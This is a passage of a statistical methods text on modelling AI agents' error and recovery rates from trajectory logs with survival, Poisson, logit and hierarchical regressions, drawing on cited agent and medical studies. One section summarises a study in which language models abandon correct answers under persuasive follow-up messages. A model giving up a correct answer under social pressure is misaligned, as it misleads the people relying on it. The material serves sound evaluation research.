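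The number of steps also depends on the program that writes the file. NVIDIA's converter puts a tool's result in the agent's step, while a related converter, NeMo Flow's *nemo-flow 0.2.0*, makes it a separate system step. Ten model calls that each lead to one tool call therefore become 20 steps in NVIDIA's file and 30 in the other, though the agent took ten turns in both. Counting only the agent's turns removes this difference. NVIDIA's *Struct AtifStep* also lists a field for the number of model calls in a step and a flag for copied steps. The analyst should drop copied steps to avoid counting the same work twice.

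Some scaffolds do not fit a step clock or a tool-call clock. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 coding scaffolds. In Aider, the model has no tools to call, so a tool-call clock would never advance. DARS-Agent explores several possible actions at some points. To try another branch, it resets the environment and replays every action from the start. The replayed actions are not new chances to err, but the abandoned branches should stay in the data because leaving a bad branch is one way this agent recovers.

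Token clocks account for how much work each step contains. Output tokens are usually the better choice, because input tokens grow with the length of the conversation even when the agent does no more work per turn. Providers count tokens differently, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, so tokens suit comparisons within one model better than comparisons between models. Some scaffolds log running totals, which the analyst must convert to per-step amounts, as Harbor does for OpenHands.

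Wall-clock time includes waiting. Kapoor and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and warn that rate limits may have distorted their timings. Inspect also measures working time, which excludes delays such as waiting for a connection or a person's approval. Working time can be too low because it may miss work that background processes do during a wait.

A row can hold all of these measures, so analysts can change the clock without labeling the logs again, though they may need to make the existing labels more precise. In the 12-step example, step 5 contains three tool calls. If the second call caused the error, the third belongs to the error state. Analysts should choose the main clock before they see the results so that they can't pick the one that favors their preferred agent.

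### Coding the covariates

Each row should give the date and, where the log has it, the exact model version that served the request, because a model's name is not enough to identify it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without notice, and that services that route requests between providers may serve differently compressed versions under one name. In Inspect, the model that answers can also differ from the one requested, for instance when a second model takes over after a refusal.

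Reasoning effort has no common scale. For Anthropic's models, Kapoor and colleagues used a "high" setting of 4,096 tokens, while OpenAI did not publish the token budgets behind its settings. "High" should therefore be a separate category for each model. In 21 of their 36 comparisons, accuracy stayed the same or fell when effort increased, which a regression could miss if it treats effort as a number with a constant effect.

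The safest way to identify a scaffold is by its exact code version, prompts and settings. Rombaut fixed each scaffold at one version because several were changing during the study. It also helps to record features such as whether the scaffold runs tests automatically and how it shortens a long conversation.

The number of tools describes a tool set poorly because one general command-line tool can replace separate tools for running programs, tests and code checks. Rombaut, whose scaffolds offered between 0 and 37 tools, therefore groups tools by what they do: read, search, edit, execute, validate or manage the state of the code repository. A yes-or-no covariate for each group makes scaffolds easier to compare.

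Analysts should assign each task's category from the task description, before looking at the runs. If they call a task "debugging" because the agent spent most of its time debugging, the category depends partly on the outcome.

Task category and scaffold version stay fixed during a run, but other covariates can change. A scaffold may send different steps to different models or load new tools, and AutoCodeRover gives the model one set of tools to search for a bug and another to write the fix. The ATIF code in Go (2026), a programming-language project, has only one list of tool definitions per run, so recording changes to the tool set requires an extra field. Conversation length, the number of earlier errors and the time since the current error began also change from step to step.

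Each row should contain only what was known when its step began. In *Multi-state Models For Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data*, Wiegrebe, Piller and colleagues (2025) impose the same condition on patients' records, allowing covariates to describe a patient's history only up to the current time.

Breaking this rule can produce a large apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that at every step in error, an agent recovers with probability 0.10 and, independently, opens a debugger with probability 0.20. The debugger has no effect on recovery, and every error ends in recovery. If the analyst groups errors by whether the agent opened the debugger at any point during the error, the recovery rate is 0.08 per step with the debugger and 0.28 without it. The debugger seems harmful only because longer errors leave more time to open it. If the analyst instead codes each row by whether the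 agent had opened the debugger before that step, both rates are 0.10.

Even with the right timing, tool use after an error may result from the error. It may also be how a scaffold helps an agent recover, so holding it fixed in the regression may remove part of the scaffold's effect. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may help, or agents with a nearly finished solution may have more to check.

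### Combining benchmarks with different label rules

Datasets define errors differently, as the two very different error rates for successful Terminal-Bench runs showed. A narrower definition can change the recovery share as well as the number of errors. Suppose 90 errors in a set of runs meet a broad definition, and agents recover from 75 of them, or 83%. A narrow definition excludes 60 minor errors, all of which the agents fixed. That leaves 30 errors and 15 recoveries, or 50%.

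The best solution is to label every benchmark by one set of rules. When that costs too much, analysts can reduce detailed labels to a narrower definition that all the datasets share. To do this, they need details about each error, such as whether the action changed anything and whether the agent could have known it was wrong. They cannot turn coarse labels into detailed ones. Labels that mark only the decisive error in a failed run omit the errors that the agent fixed, and labels for whole runs, like those of Kapoor and colleagues, show that an agent corrected itself but not how long it took.

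If each benchmark has its own rule for labelling errors, a difference in error rates between two benchmarks could come from the tasks or from the rules. Labelling a sample of runs from each benchmark under both rules helps to separate these two causes. The comparison should cover each agent separately, because the broader rule adds more errors for an agent that makes many minor slips than for one that makes few.

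The same written rule can still work differently on different logs. ReInBench's desktop runs include screenshots but its web runs do not, so Duan and colleagues had to rely on written feedback and details of the page elements the agent selected when coding the web runs. The recovery share was 32.8% on the web tasks and 54.8% on the desktop tasks. This gap may partly reflect recoveries that the web logs did not record, as well as differences in agents and tasks.

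## Regressing transition rates on model, scaffold and task

Dividing events by exposure gives each cell (a combination of model, scaffold and benchmark or task category) its own rates. Seven models, three scaffolds and ten task categories make 210 cells, and many of them will contain few or no recoveries. A regression can describe all 210 error rates with 18 numbers: one baseline rate, six factors for the other models, two for the other scaffolds and nine for the other categories. It needs another 18 for the recovery rates. Using so few numbers requires an assumption about how the factors combine.

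### The proportional-intensity model

In the most common form of the regression, the intensity of moving from state k to state l is a baseline multiplied by a factor that depends on the covariates:

λ(k→l | x) = λ₀(k→l) · exp(β(k→l) · x)

Here x is the list of covariates for one row of data. One entry might be 1 if the agent uses scaffold 2 and 0 if it uses scaffold 1. The list β(k→l) contains a coefficient for each covariate, and β · x is the sum of each covariate times its coefficient. The baseline λ₀(k→l) is the rate when every covariate is zero, and it may change over time.

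The exponential keeps the rate positive and turns sums of coefficients into products of factors. For a covariate that is 0 or 1, e^β is the rate ratio, so a coefficient of 0.69 doubles the rate and one of −0.69 halves it.

Each transition has its own coefficients, so the regression can show, for example, whether a scaffold that runs tests automatically doubles the recovery rate but leaves the error rate unchanged. Gorfine and colleagues analyse a medical trial in which effects differed in this way between transitions. Among 929 patients with colon cancer, a combination of two drugs multiplied the rate of recurrence by 0.60, but among patients whose cancer had returned, it multiplied the death rate by 1.27 (95% interval about 1.01 to 1.58). A single coefficient for both transitions would have hidden this difference. The second ratio may be biased, because it compares only patients who relapsed.

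"Proportional" means that a covariate multiplies the rate by the same factor at all times. If scaffold 2 doubles the recovery rate just after an error, it must also double it 30 steps later. The simplest regression also assumes that the factor is the same for every AI model and every kind of task. Analysts can relax both assumptions by adding interactions, extra coefficients that let a covariate's effect depend on time or on another covariate.

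### From the likelihood to a Poisson regression

Maximum likelihood estimation sets the coefficients to the values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose a run in error recovers at rate r and fails at rate b, and the log records exactly when each move happened. The probability that neither has happened after time τ is e^(−(r+b)τ). A stay in the error state that lasts for time τ contributes r · e^(−(r+b)τ) to the likelihood if it ends in recovery, b · e^(−(r+b)τ) if it ends in failure, and e^(−(r+b)τ) if it is censored.

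Multiplying these terms over all stays, with n recoveries, m failures and a total time T in error, gives

L = rⁿ e^(−rT) · bᵐ e^(−bT).

One factor contains only r and the other only b, so an analyst can estimate the two rates separately. The log of the recovery factor is n log r − rT. Its slope, n/r − T, is zero at r = n/T, the number of recoveries divided by the exposure. Censored stays add to T but not to n.

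The same separation works with covariates and with rates that change over time. *Estimation of Semi-Markov Multi-state Models* (Asanjarani, Liquet and Nazarathy, 2020) shows that the likelihood splits into one piece per transition if no two transitions share a parameter. Ordinary survival software for a single event, such as death, can then fit each piece.

For constant rates, even survival software is unnecessary. If n followed a Poisson distribution with mean rT, its log-likelihood would be n log r − rT plus terms that do not involve r. This is the expression above, so a Poisson regression gives the same estimates. For row i, with exposure Tᵢ and expected number of recoveries μᵢ, the regression is

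log μᵢ = log Tᵢ + α + β · xᵢ,

where α is the log of the baseline rate. The term log Tᵢ is the offset, which has a fixed coefficient of 1 because twice the exposure should produce twice the recoveries. In the programming language R, the command is `glm(recoveries ~ model + scaffold + offset(log(steps)), family = poisson)`, and a second command with errors and on-track steps fits the error rate.

Holford published this equivalence in 1980. Laird and Olivier (1981) reached it independently in *Covariance Analysis of Censored Survival Data Using Log-Linear Analysis Techniques* and also credited Aitkin and Clayton. In the Princeton lecture notes *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model*, Rodríguez stresses that the events need not follow a Poisson distribution. A stay in error can end in at most one recovery, so its recovery count isn't Poisson, but the method still works because the two likelihoods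 are proportional. Rodríguez also notes that adding up rows with identical covariates changes neither the estimates nor their standard errors.

Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, apply the method to a model much like the one for agents. People in their data are healthy, disabled or dead, and disabled people can recover, so there are four transitions, each with its own Poisson regression. Lim and colleagues trace the idea to Sverdrup in 1965 and point out that once the problem is in this form, any method that can use a Poisson likelihood will work, including tree ensembles and neural networks.

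The derivation requires a complete record of the moves between states. If annotators check an agent's state only at every tenth step, the agent may have erred and recovered between two checks. Jackson's R package msm handles such data by calculating the probability of getting from one observed state to the next by any possible path. *Transition patterns of metabolism-weight phenotypes over time*, a health study in China, used msm to estimate how sex, age and blood measurements affect moves between six states. Agent researchers who have a label for every step don't need this calculation.

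### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, and the logs give these constructed totals for the error state.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 recoveries in 200 steps (0.10) | 30 recoveries in 150 steps (0.20) |
| Model 2 | 30 recoveries in 150 steps (0.20) | 12 recoveries in 40 steps (0.30) |

Switching from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 doubles model 1's recovery rate from 0.10 to 0.20 per step. In scaffold 1, switching from model 1 to model 2 also doubles the rate. If these effects multiply, model 2 should recover at 0.10 × 2 × 2 = 0.40 per step in scaffold 2. The observed rate is 0.30, so the interaction ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Scaffold 2 seems to help model 2 less than it helps model 1.

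The evidence for this is very weak. The standard error of a log rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of events, however many steps the agent spent in error. For the log of the interaction ratio, the four cells combine to give

√(1/20 + 1/30 + 1/30 + 1/12) = 0.447.

The 95% interval is exp(log 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.447), or about 0.31 to 1.80. Scaffold 2 may be much less or much more useful to model 2 than to model 1.

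A regression without the interaction spreads the misfit over all four cells instead of fitting three exactly. It estimates a rate ratio of 1.77 each for the scaffold and the model. It predicts 13.5 recoveries in the last cell, and 12 occurred. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, but with so few recoveries, a real interaction could also go undetected.

The interval would still just include 1 if every cell had nine times the current data and the same rates. Detecting a true ratio of 0.75 with 80% probability would take about 19 times the current data, or over 1,700 recoveries. More runs of model 2 in scaffold 2 would help most at first, because that cell contributes 42% of the variance, but even unlimited data there would reduce the standard error only to 0.34.

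These calculations treat recoveries as independent, but recoveries within a run or task are often correlated, and standard errors that account for this clustering are usually larger. A study with many models and scaffolds will therefore rarely have enough recoveries to estimate each interaction separately. But leaving out all the interactions is a strong assumption. Partial pooling is a compromise that shrinks uncertain interactions towards zero.

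### Regression when time comes in steps

In the usual layout, a step can contain at most one transition, so a recovery probability cannot exceed 1. A Poisson regression can still predict a probability above 1. Two common alternatives keep predictions within the limit, and both use the step rows directly.

Logistic regression, also called the logit model, makes the log of the odds depend on the covariates:

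log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β · x,

where p is the probability of the transition at that step. The complementary log-log model uses a different transformation:

log(−log(1 − p)) = α + β · x.

The second formula follows from p = 1 − e^(−λ), the conversion for a state with one exit, which gives λ = −log(1 − p). The formula's coefficients are therefore log rate ratios, while those of the logit model are log odds ratios. Rodríguez notes in *Discrete Time Models* that researchers use the logit far more often, probably because they know it better and more software supports it.

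The two kinds of ratio agree when transitions are rare but differ when they are common. The table shows the effect of doubling the underlying intensity.

| Probability per step before | Probability after | Rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.190 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.510 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 2 | 3.00 |

Errors are often rare enough per step that the choice doesn't matter. Recoveries may be too frequent for that, since agents in ReInBench made half of their recoveries within two or three steps. If a scaffold doubles the intensities of both error and recovery, its odds ratio could be 2.0 for errors and 2.4 for recoveries, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the scaffold affects recovery more. Reporting predicted probabilities alongside the coefficients avoids this mistake.

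The choice also changes what counts as an interaction. In the two-by-two example, multiplying rates predicts 0.40 for the last cell, the complementary log-log model predicts 0.38 and the logit predicts 0.36. Adding the two improvements predicts 0.30, the observed rate. So the scaffold helps model 2 less in relative terms, but it adds 0.10 to the recovery rate of both models. A claim that a scaffold helps one model more than another should therefore include the scale of the comparison.

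Logit models for moves in both directions are well established outside AI. In *Markov models for covariate dependence of binary sequences* (1985), Muenz and Rubinstein described fitting a separate logistic regression for each direction. *Assessment of Demographic and Socio-Behavioral Factors on Adherence to HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* uses this approach to model how patients move between taking and missing doses. It also uses a simpler model that treats each dose as independent of the previous ones. *Simultaneous evaluation of abstinence and relapse using a Markov chain model* follows smokers as they quit and relapse, and lets the probabilities of quitting and relapsing differ between people.

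An agent in error can fail as well as recover, and a multinomial logit handles both exits at once. It compares each exit with staying in error:

log(p_recover / p_stay) = α₁ + β₁ · x

log(p_fail / p_stay) = α₂ + β₂ · x

The three probabilities add up to 1, so a change in one must be offset in the others. Agents A and B from the first section both fail from the error state with probability 0.05 per step. A recovers with probability 0.05 and stays in error with probability 0.90, while B recovers with probability 0.20 and stays in error with probability 0.75. The failure ratio p_fail/p_stay is therefore 0.056 for A and 0.067 for B. The regression would estimate B's failure ratio at 1.2 times A's only because B stays in error less often, even though both agents are equally likely to fail at each step.

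### Rates that depend on time already spent in error

One way to handle a long tail of recovery times, like the one in ReInBench, is to divide the time since the error began into bands and give each band its own baseline rate. The Poisson regression still works, with a separate α for each band. Rodríguez recommends narrow bands where the rate changes quickly and wide ones where it changes slowly. The constructed example below has 100 errors.

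| Steps already spent in error | Exposure, in steps | Recoveries | Rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 170 | 51 | 0.30 |
| 2–9 | 280 | 28 | 0.10 |
| 10 or more | 400 | 8 | 0.02 |
| All | 850 | 87 | 0.10 |

The overall rate of 0.10 is far too low for new errors and far too high for old ones. It also depends on how long the evaluation lets errors continue. Suppose the same agent runs in a second scaffold that stops a run once an error has lasted ten steps. The last band disappears, leaving 79 recoveries in 450 steps, a rate of 0.18. The agent appears to recover 1.7 times as fast in the second scaffold, although that scaffold only cuts off the slow cases. A regression with age bands compares errors of the same age and correctly shows no difference between the scaffolds.

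Bands are therefore most important when agents' errors remain under observation for different lengths of time, for example because the agents have different step limits. They are also necessary for questions about timing, such as how long a monitor should wait before intervening. Simple counts are enough to estimate the share of errors that agents eventually fix if few runs end early. With only a dozen recoveries, the data may support no more than two bands. A falling recovery rate may mean only that agents fix the easy errors first.

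Other models don't need bands. A Weibull model describes a steadily rising or falling rate with one extra parameter. In a Cox model, the baseline can take any shape over time, and the analyst can estimate the coefficients without estimating the baseline. Each time a run recovers, the method compares that run's covariates with those of all the runs that could have recovered at the same moment. Miah, Goeman and colleagues (2024) fit a separate Cox model to each transition in *Variable selection via fused sparse-group lasso penalized multi-state models incorporating molecular data*, using a framework from Putter and colleagues. For recovery, the clock should restart at each new error so that the method compares errors of the same age.

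All these versions assume that a scaffold multiplies the rate by the same factor at every age of the error. To test this, an analyst can let the scaffold's coefficient differ between age bands. For example, automatic tests might triple the recovery rate in the first two steps after an error, when their output is new, and have no effect after that. A single rate ratio would then be an average that depends on how many old errors the dataset contains.

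Comparing only the recovery times of errors that agents fixed can give the wrong ratio of recovery rates, because those times also depend on the failure rate. Asanjarani and colleagues distinguish two ways to describe how a process moves between states. One uses transition intensities, and the other uses the probability of each exit and the length of the stay given that exit. In the second, the coefficients for length do not show how often each exit happens. With a constant recovery rate r and failure rate b, errors that end in recovery last 1/(r+b) steps on average. In the example, fixed errors last an average of 10 steps for agent A and 4 for agent B, a ratio of 2.5, although B's recovery rate is four times A's.

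### Sharing coefficients between transitions

Giving each transition its own coefficients requires many parameters. In the example with seven models, three scaffolds and ten task categories, the four transitions need 68 coefficients and four baselines before any interactions are added. Using the same coefficient for two transitions reduces the amount of data needed, provided the covariate affects both in the same way.

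*Mild Cognitive Impairment* shares coefficients like this. For instance, it assumes that sex has the same effect on a person's next state whether the person now has normal cognition or a mild impairment. In leukaemia, Miah and colleagues expect a biomarker to have similar effects on a first and a second relapse, so they penalise the difference between the two coefficients instead of forcing them to be equal. The coefficients then stay close together unless the data support a larger difference.

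A regression for agents can give recovery from a run's first error and recovery from its later errors separate baseline rates but the same scaffold coefficient. Suppose scaffold 1 has 40 recoveries in 400 steps from first errors and scaffold 2 has 40 in 200, so scaffold 2's recovery rate is 2.0 times scaffold 1's. For later errors, scaffold 1 has 8 recoveries in 112 steps and scaffold 2 has 8 in 80, a ratio of 1.4. The 95% interval for this second ratio is about 0.5 to 3.7, which makes the estimate almost useless on its own. With a shared coefficient, the common ratio is 1.9, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.8.

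The extra precision comes from assuming that the scaffold helps equally with both kinds of error. The data are consistent with this assumption, but also with a moderate difference. Sharing one scaffold effect across both kinds of error is easiest to defend when there is a reason to expect similar effects, such as when the scaffold gives the agent the same test results after every error.

Errors and recoveries should have separate coefficients. A better model would presumably err less and recover more, so its coefficients for the two rates should have opposite signs. A regression that used one coefficient for both and reversed its sign for recoveries would assume that whatever prevents errors also speeds up recovery by the same factor. That regression could not represent a pattern like the one in ReInBench, where Kimi K2.5 erred less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but recovered from a smaller share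 of its errors.

### Survival regressions on language models

No published study appears to have used agent trajectories to fit separate regressions for error and recovery. The closest work models only the time until a single event.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose between taking a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. The study covered 84,540 trajectories from eight model families, including older models such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Every model faced the same 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the agent's persona, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

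Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to individual steps, with a separate baseline for each step and coefficients for the conditions and the model family. The separate baselines were sensible because agents' rate of taking the early reward changed between steps. Agents took it in 14,025 trajectories, about one in six. A constant probability of about 1% per step would produce that total, but the reported rate at the start was 6.2%, so many of the agents that gave in did so immediately. Seeing other agents' choices had almost no effect on how often agents gave in.

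An analyst would use this same discrete-time regression for the error probability q, and the balanced design makes it easy to separate the effects of the conditions from those of the models. But taking the reward is a choice that the game allows, and it ends the run, so the study has no error state from which an agent could recover.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studies conversations rather than agents using tools. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered questions from 39 academic subjects. When a model's first answer was correct, it received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change its answer, for example by appealing to experts or to emotion. The event was the first answer that contradicted the correct one. The data contain 36,951 turns.

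The Cox models included the language model, subject, difficulty, message length and semantic drift, which measures how much the meaning of the messages changes. A sudden change from one message to the next sharply increased the risk of a wrong answer, while a large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to shifting conversations. Selection could also explain the lower risk, because a conversation that has had several large shifts without a wrong answer probably involves a model with high confidence in its answer.

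Letting the effect of drift differ between language models increased the number of covariates from 21 to 53 but barely improved the predictions. The C-index, the share of pairs of conversations that the regression ranks correctly by time of failure, rose from 0.861 to 0.868. Tests showed that the effects of important drift measures changed over time.

Li and colleagues got better predictions from accelerated failure time models, in which covariates stretch or shrink the time until the event, than from Cox models, in which covariates multiply the rate. The integrated Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities, was 0.18 for the basic Weibull accelerated model and 0.34 for the Cox models. This is not necessarily a reason for agent researchers to abandon intensities, because the accelerated models used summaries of drift over a whole conversation. If those summaries covered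 only the turns before a failure, they would partly encode the time of failure, since longer conversations accumulate more drift.

In Li and colleagues' analysis, a conversation ends at the first wrong answer, even if the model would have corrected itself on the next turn. Measuring recovery would mean continuing the conversation, labelling the later answers and fitting a second regression to the turns that follow a wrong answer. Turns after a correction could then go back into the first regression, with the model's earlier mistakes as a covariate.

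## Pooling sparse recoveries across benchmarks

Suppose an agent spends six steps in error on one benchmark and never recovers. Its estimated recovery rate there is 0/6. If a regression gives this combination of agent and benchmark its own coefficient, the best-fitting value is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. In practice, the software lowers the coefficient until it reaches a stopping rule, then reports a large negative number with a very large standard error.

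The estimate would also be zero after 60 steps without a recovery, although 60 steps are much stronger evidence of a low rate. An agent with a true recovery rate of 0.20 per step would have a 30% chance of going six steps without recovering, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of going 60.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

Fitting each cell on its own is called no pooling, and it produces the zeros above. Complete pooling adds up the recoveries and exposure from all cells and gives every cell the same rate. This removes the zeros, but also the differences between agents that the evaluation was meant to find.

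Partial pooling estimates each cell's rate from its own data and from the distribution of rates across cells. *Bayesian multistate modelling of incomplete chronic disease burden data* (Jackson, Zapata-Diomedi and Woodcock, 2021) uses partial pooling to estimate how often people with chronic diseases die from them in 17 areas of England, because the data from a single area were often too weak.

The simplest version for recovery rates combines a Gamma distribution with Poisson counts. In this constructed example, recovery rates vary across cells according to a Gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 20. (This "rate" is a parameter of the distribution, not a transition rate.) The mean is 4/20 = 0.20 recoveries per step and the standard deviation is √4/20 = 0.10. This distribution is the prior, which describes what an analyst expects of a cell before seeing its data. After n recoveries in T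 steps, the posterior for that cell's rate is another Gamma distribution, with shape 4 + n and rate 20 + T. Its mean is

(4 + n) / (20 + T),

so the prior has the same effect as 4 extra recoveries in 20 extra steps.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0 recoveries in 6 steps | 60 recoveries in 400 steps |
| Rate from the cell's own data | 0 | 0.150 |
| Posterior mean | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.077 | 0.019 |
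| 95% interval | 0.04 to 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| Weight on the cell's own data | 23% | 95% |
| Probability that the rate is below 0.10 | 26% | 0.1% |

The posterior means are nearly equal, but most of cell 1's estimate comes from other cells, while almost all of cell 2's comes from its own 400 steps. Ranking by posterior mean would put cell 1 slightly ahead, though its agent has never recovered. This ranking would also reward developers of poor agents for testing them as little as possible, since an agent with hardly any data gets a nearly average score. Publishing the interval, or the probability that the rate is below some acceptable level, removes most of that advantage.

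The amount of pooling depends on how much the rates vary between cells. With the same mean of 0.20 but a standard deviation of 0.03 (shape 40, rate 200), the posterior means become 0.194 and 0.167. With a standard deviation of 0.20 (shape 1, rate 5), they are 0.091 and 0.151. Cell 1's estimate therefore depends heavily on the spread, which the analyst has to estimate from all the cells together. Treating this estimate of the spread as known makes the intervals too narrow. Jackson and colleagues point out that a full hierarchical model avoids this by including the uncertainty about the spread.

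### The full model for error and recovery rates

A single Gamma distribution treats the cells as an unordered list, but many of them share a model, a scaffold or a benchmark. If an agent has few recoveries on one benchmark, results for the same model elsewhere are more informative than results for an unrelated model. The full model therefore adds random effects to the log-rate regression. For model m, scaffold a, benchmark b and task i within that benchmark, the recovery rate is

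log r = μ + β · x + u(m) + v(a) + w(b) + z(i) + interactions,

where μ is the average log rate and β · x contains any recorded covariates. Each random effect is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. All models share one spread, all scaffolds share another, and so on. The interactions let a model do unusually well in one scaffold, on one benchmark or on one task, and let scaffolds vary across benchmarks and tasks. A second equation of the same form describes the error rate q, with its own average, coefficients and spreads.

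This model pulls interactions towards zero, so a cell without recoveries no longer produces an infinite coefficient. The two-by-two example in the previous section gave an interaction ratio of 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.80. If log interaction ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate becomes 0.95, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.36. With only 92 recoveries, the estimate should stay close to 1, the ratio for no interaction.

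Nobody seems to have fitted this pair of equations to agent logs. The closest work applies the same structure to whether agents succeed. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the collection that Kapoor and colleagues built. Their model predicts the log-odds of success from random effects for all the factors above. They estimated these spreads:

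| Source of variation | Number of groups | Spread (log-odds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 9 | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |
| Task within benchmark | 1,117 | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Task × scaffold | 2,394 | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Task × model | 18,856 | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Scaffold | 13 | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Model | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 21 | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 |
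| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 287 | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |
| Benchmark × model | 182 | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Model × scaffold | 209 | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |

Success varies much more between tasks than between models. The odds of success are 11 times as high on a task one standard deviation easier than average, and 2.2 times as high for a model one standard deviation better than average. If recovery rates vary between tasks to a similar extent, leaving out the task effect would make the intervals for models and scaffolds far too narrow, because the regression would treat ten recoveries on one easy task as ten independent pieces of evidence.

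Recovery data are much scarcer than success data. ReInBench has 725 recoveries, four agents and one run per agent and task, which is too little data to estimate ten spreads. A sensible first model for a dataset of that size would include the task effect, ordinary coefficients for the agents and little else.

### Correlated error and recovery effects

A model that makes fewer errors may also be better at fixing them. To allow for this, the analyst gives each model a pair of effects, one on log q and one on log r, and treats the pair as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution with an unknown correlation. Scaffolds and tasks can have pairs of effects too.

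Yiu, Farewell and Tom (2017), in *Clustered multi-state models with observation-level random effects, mover-stayer effects and dynamic covariates*, found such a link in 743 patients with psoriatic arthritis, whose finger joints repeatedly become inflamed and recover. Their model gives each patient a random effect at each clinic visit. It adds this effect to the log rate of inflammation, and adds the effect multiplied by a coefficient to the log rate of recovery. They estimated the coefficient at −0.38 (95% interval −0.42 to −0.35). When a patient's random effect was one standard deviation above average, their joints became inflamed 4.2 times as fast and recovered 0.58 times as fast.

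Their version uses a single random effect for both transitions, which assumes that the effects on the two transitions are perfectly correlated. That is too strict for agents, because the desktop agent with the fewest errors in ReInBench did not have the highest recovery rate. Separate effects for each transition can represent this pattern.

If models' error rates and recovery rates are correlated, plentiful data on errors can inform estimates of recovery. Suppose the correlation is −0.6, both spreads are 0.5, and a new model has half the average error rate. The regression then predicts a recovery rate about 1.5 times the average before any recoveries are observed. This is useful only if the correlation is well known, and a handful of models is too few to estimate it precisely. Even if the effects of seven models were known exactly and had a correlation of −0.6, the 95% interval for the correlation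 among models in general would run from −0.93 to 0.28. A prior that favours weak correlations is therefore a reasonable precaution.

### Priors for the spreads

The spreads also need priors. Hardy and colleagues used the default in the R package brms, the positive half of a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. This default is very wide for log rates. Its median is a spread of 1.9, at which a group at the 97.5th percentile would recover about 1,800 times as fast as one at the 2.5th.

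Jackson and colleagues start from that ratio instead. They guessed that a high-risk area would have five times the fatality rate of a low-risk area and considered 50 times a plausible upper limit. They then searched for a Gamma prior on the spread that matched both numbers. For a normal distribution of log rates with spread σ, the ratio is e^(3.92σ), so their guess implies a spread of 0.41 and their limit a spread of 1.0. An analyst of agents could use a similar prior, the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 0.5, which has a median ratio of about 3.8 and puts 95% of its probability below a ratio of 47. This approach helps because people who know the agents can argue about a ratio more easily than about a variance.

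The prior hardly matters when there are dozens of groups, but it can decide the answer when there are only three scaffolds. Suppose an analyst knew exactly how three scaffolds affected the log recovery rate, and the standard deviation of those effects was 0.5. The 95% interval for the spread among scaffolds in general would still run from 0.26 to 3.1. At the lower end, a very good scaffold recovers 2.8 times as fast as a very poor one, and at the upper end, more than 200,000 times as fast. Running more tasks cannot narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only three scaffolds. Seven models with the same standard deviation would give an interval from 0.32 to 1.10.

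Hardy and colleagues had 13 scaffolds, and their interval for the scaffold spread still ran from 0.06 to 1.74. One reason is that 11 of the 13 ran on only one benchmark, which makes a scaffold's general effect hard to distinguish from its effect on that benchmark. (No amount of pooling can recover a contrast that the design leaves out entirely.)

An analyst who only wants to compare three particular scaffolds can give each an ordinary coefficient and avoid estimating the spread across scaffolds. Predicting how a fourth, untested scaffold would perform requires that spread, and three scaffolds are too few to support the prediction without a strong prior.

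Even partial pooling fails when events are very rare. Jackson and colleagues could not get separate estimates for each city region for stomach cancer or for uterine cancer, which had 75 deaths in the data overall. Their hierarchical model could estimate how these diseases varied between areas only under restrictions that they call arbitrarily strong. An evaluation with a dozen recoveries in total has the same problem, and may support only one overall rate with a wide interval.

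### Successive versions of one model

Two versions of one model are likely to behave more alike than models from different companies, but the random effects above treat all models as equally unrelated. Hardy and colleagues even count GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two separate draws from the population of models.

One way to use this is to give each family of models its own effect and let versions vary around it by a smaller amount. When versions come in a clear order, the analyst can instead let each one start from its predecessor:

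u(new version) = u(previous version) + change,

where the change is a draw from a normal distribution with a small spread. Jackson and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they assume that disease rates change smoothly from one year of age to the next.

The choice matters most just after a release, when data are scarce. Suppose the previous version recovers at a well-measured 0.20 per step, which is also the average for all models. The new version has made 5 recoveries in 50 steps, a rate of 0.10. The estimate for the new version is about 0.14 if models are unrelated draws with a spread of 0.5, and about 0.18 if changes between versions have a spread of 0.2.

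The second estimate is better if updates usually change little. But if this update damaged the agent's ability to recover, the closer tie hides most of the damage until more data arrive. Evaluators who test new versions to catch such regressions should therefore use a looser tie, or a distribution of changes that allows an occasional large jump, and report the new version's own rate next to the pooled one.

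### Pooling whole rows of the transition matrix

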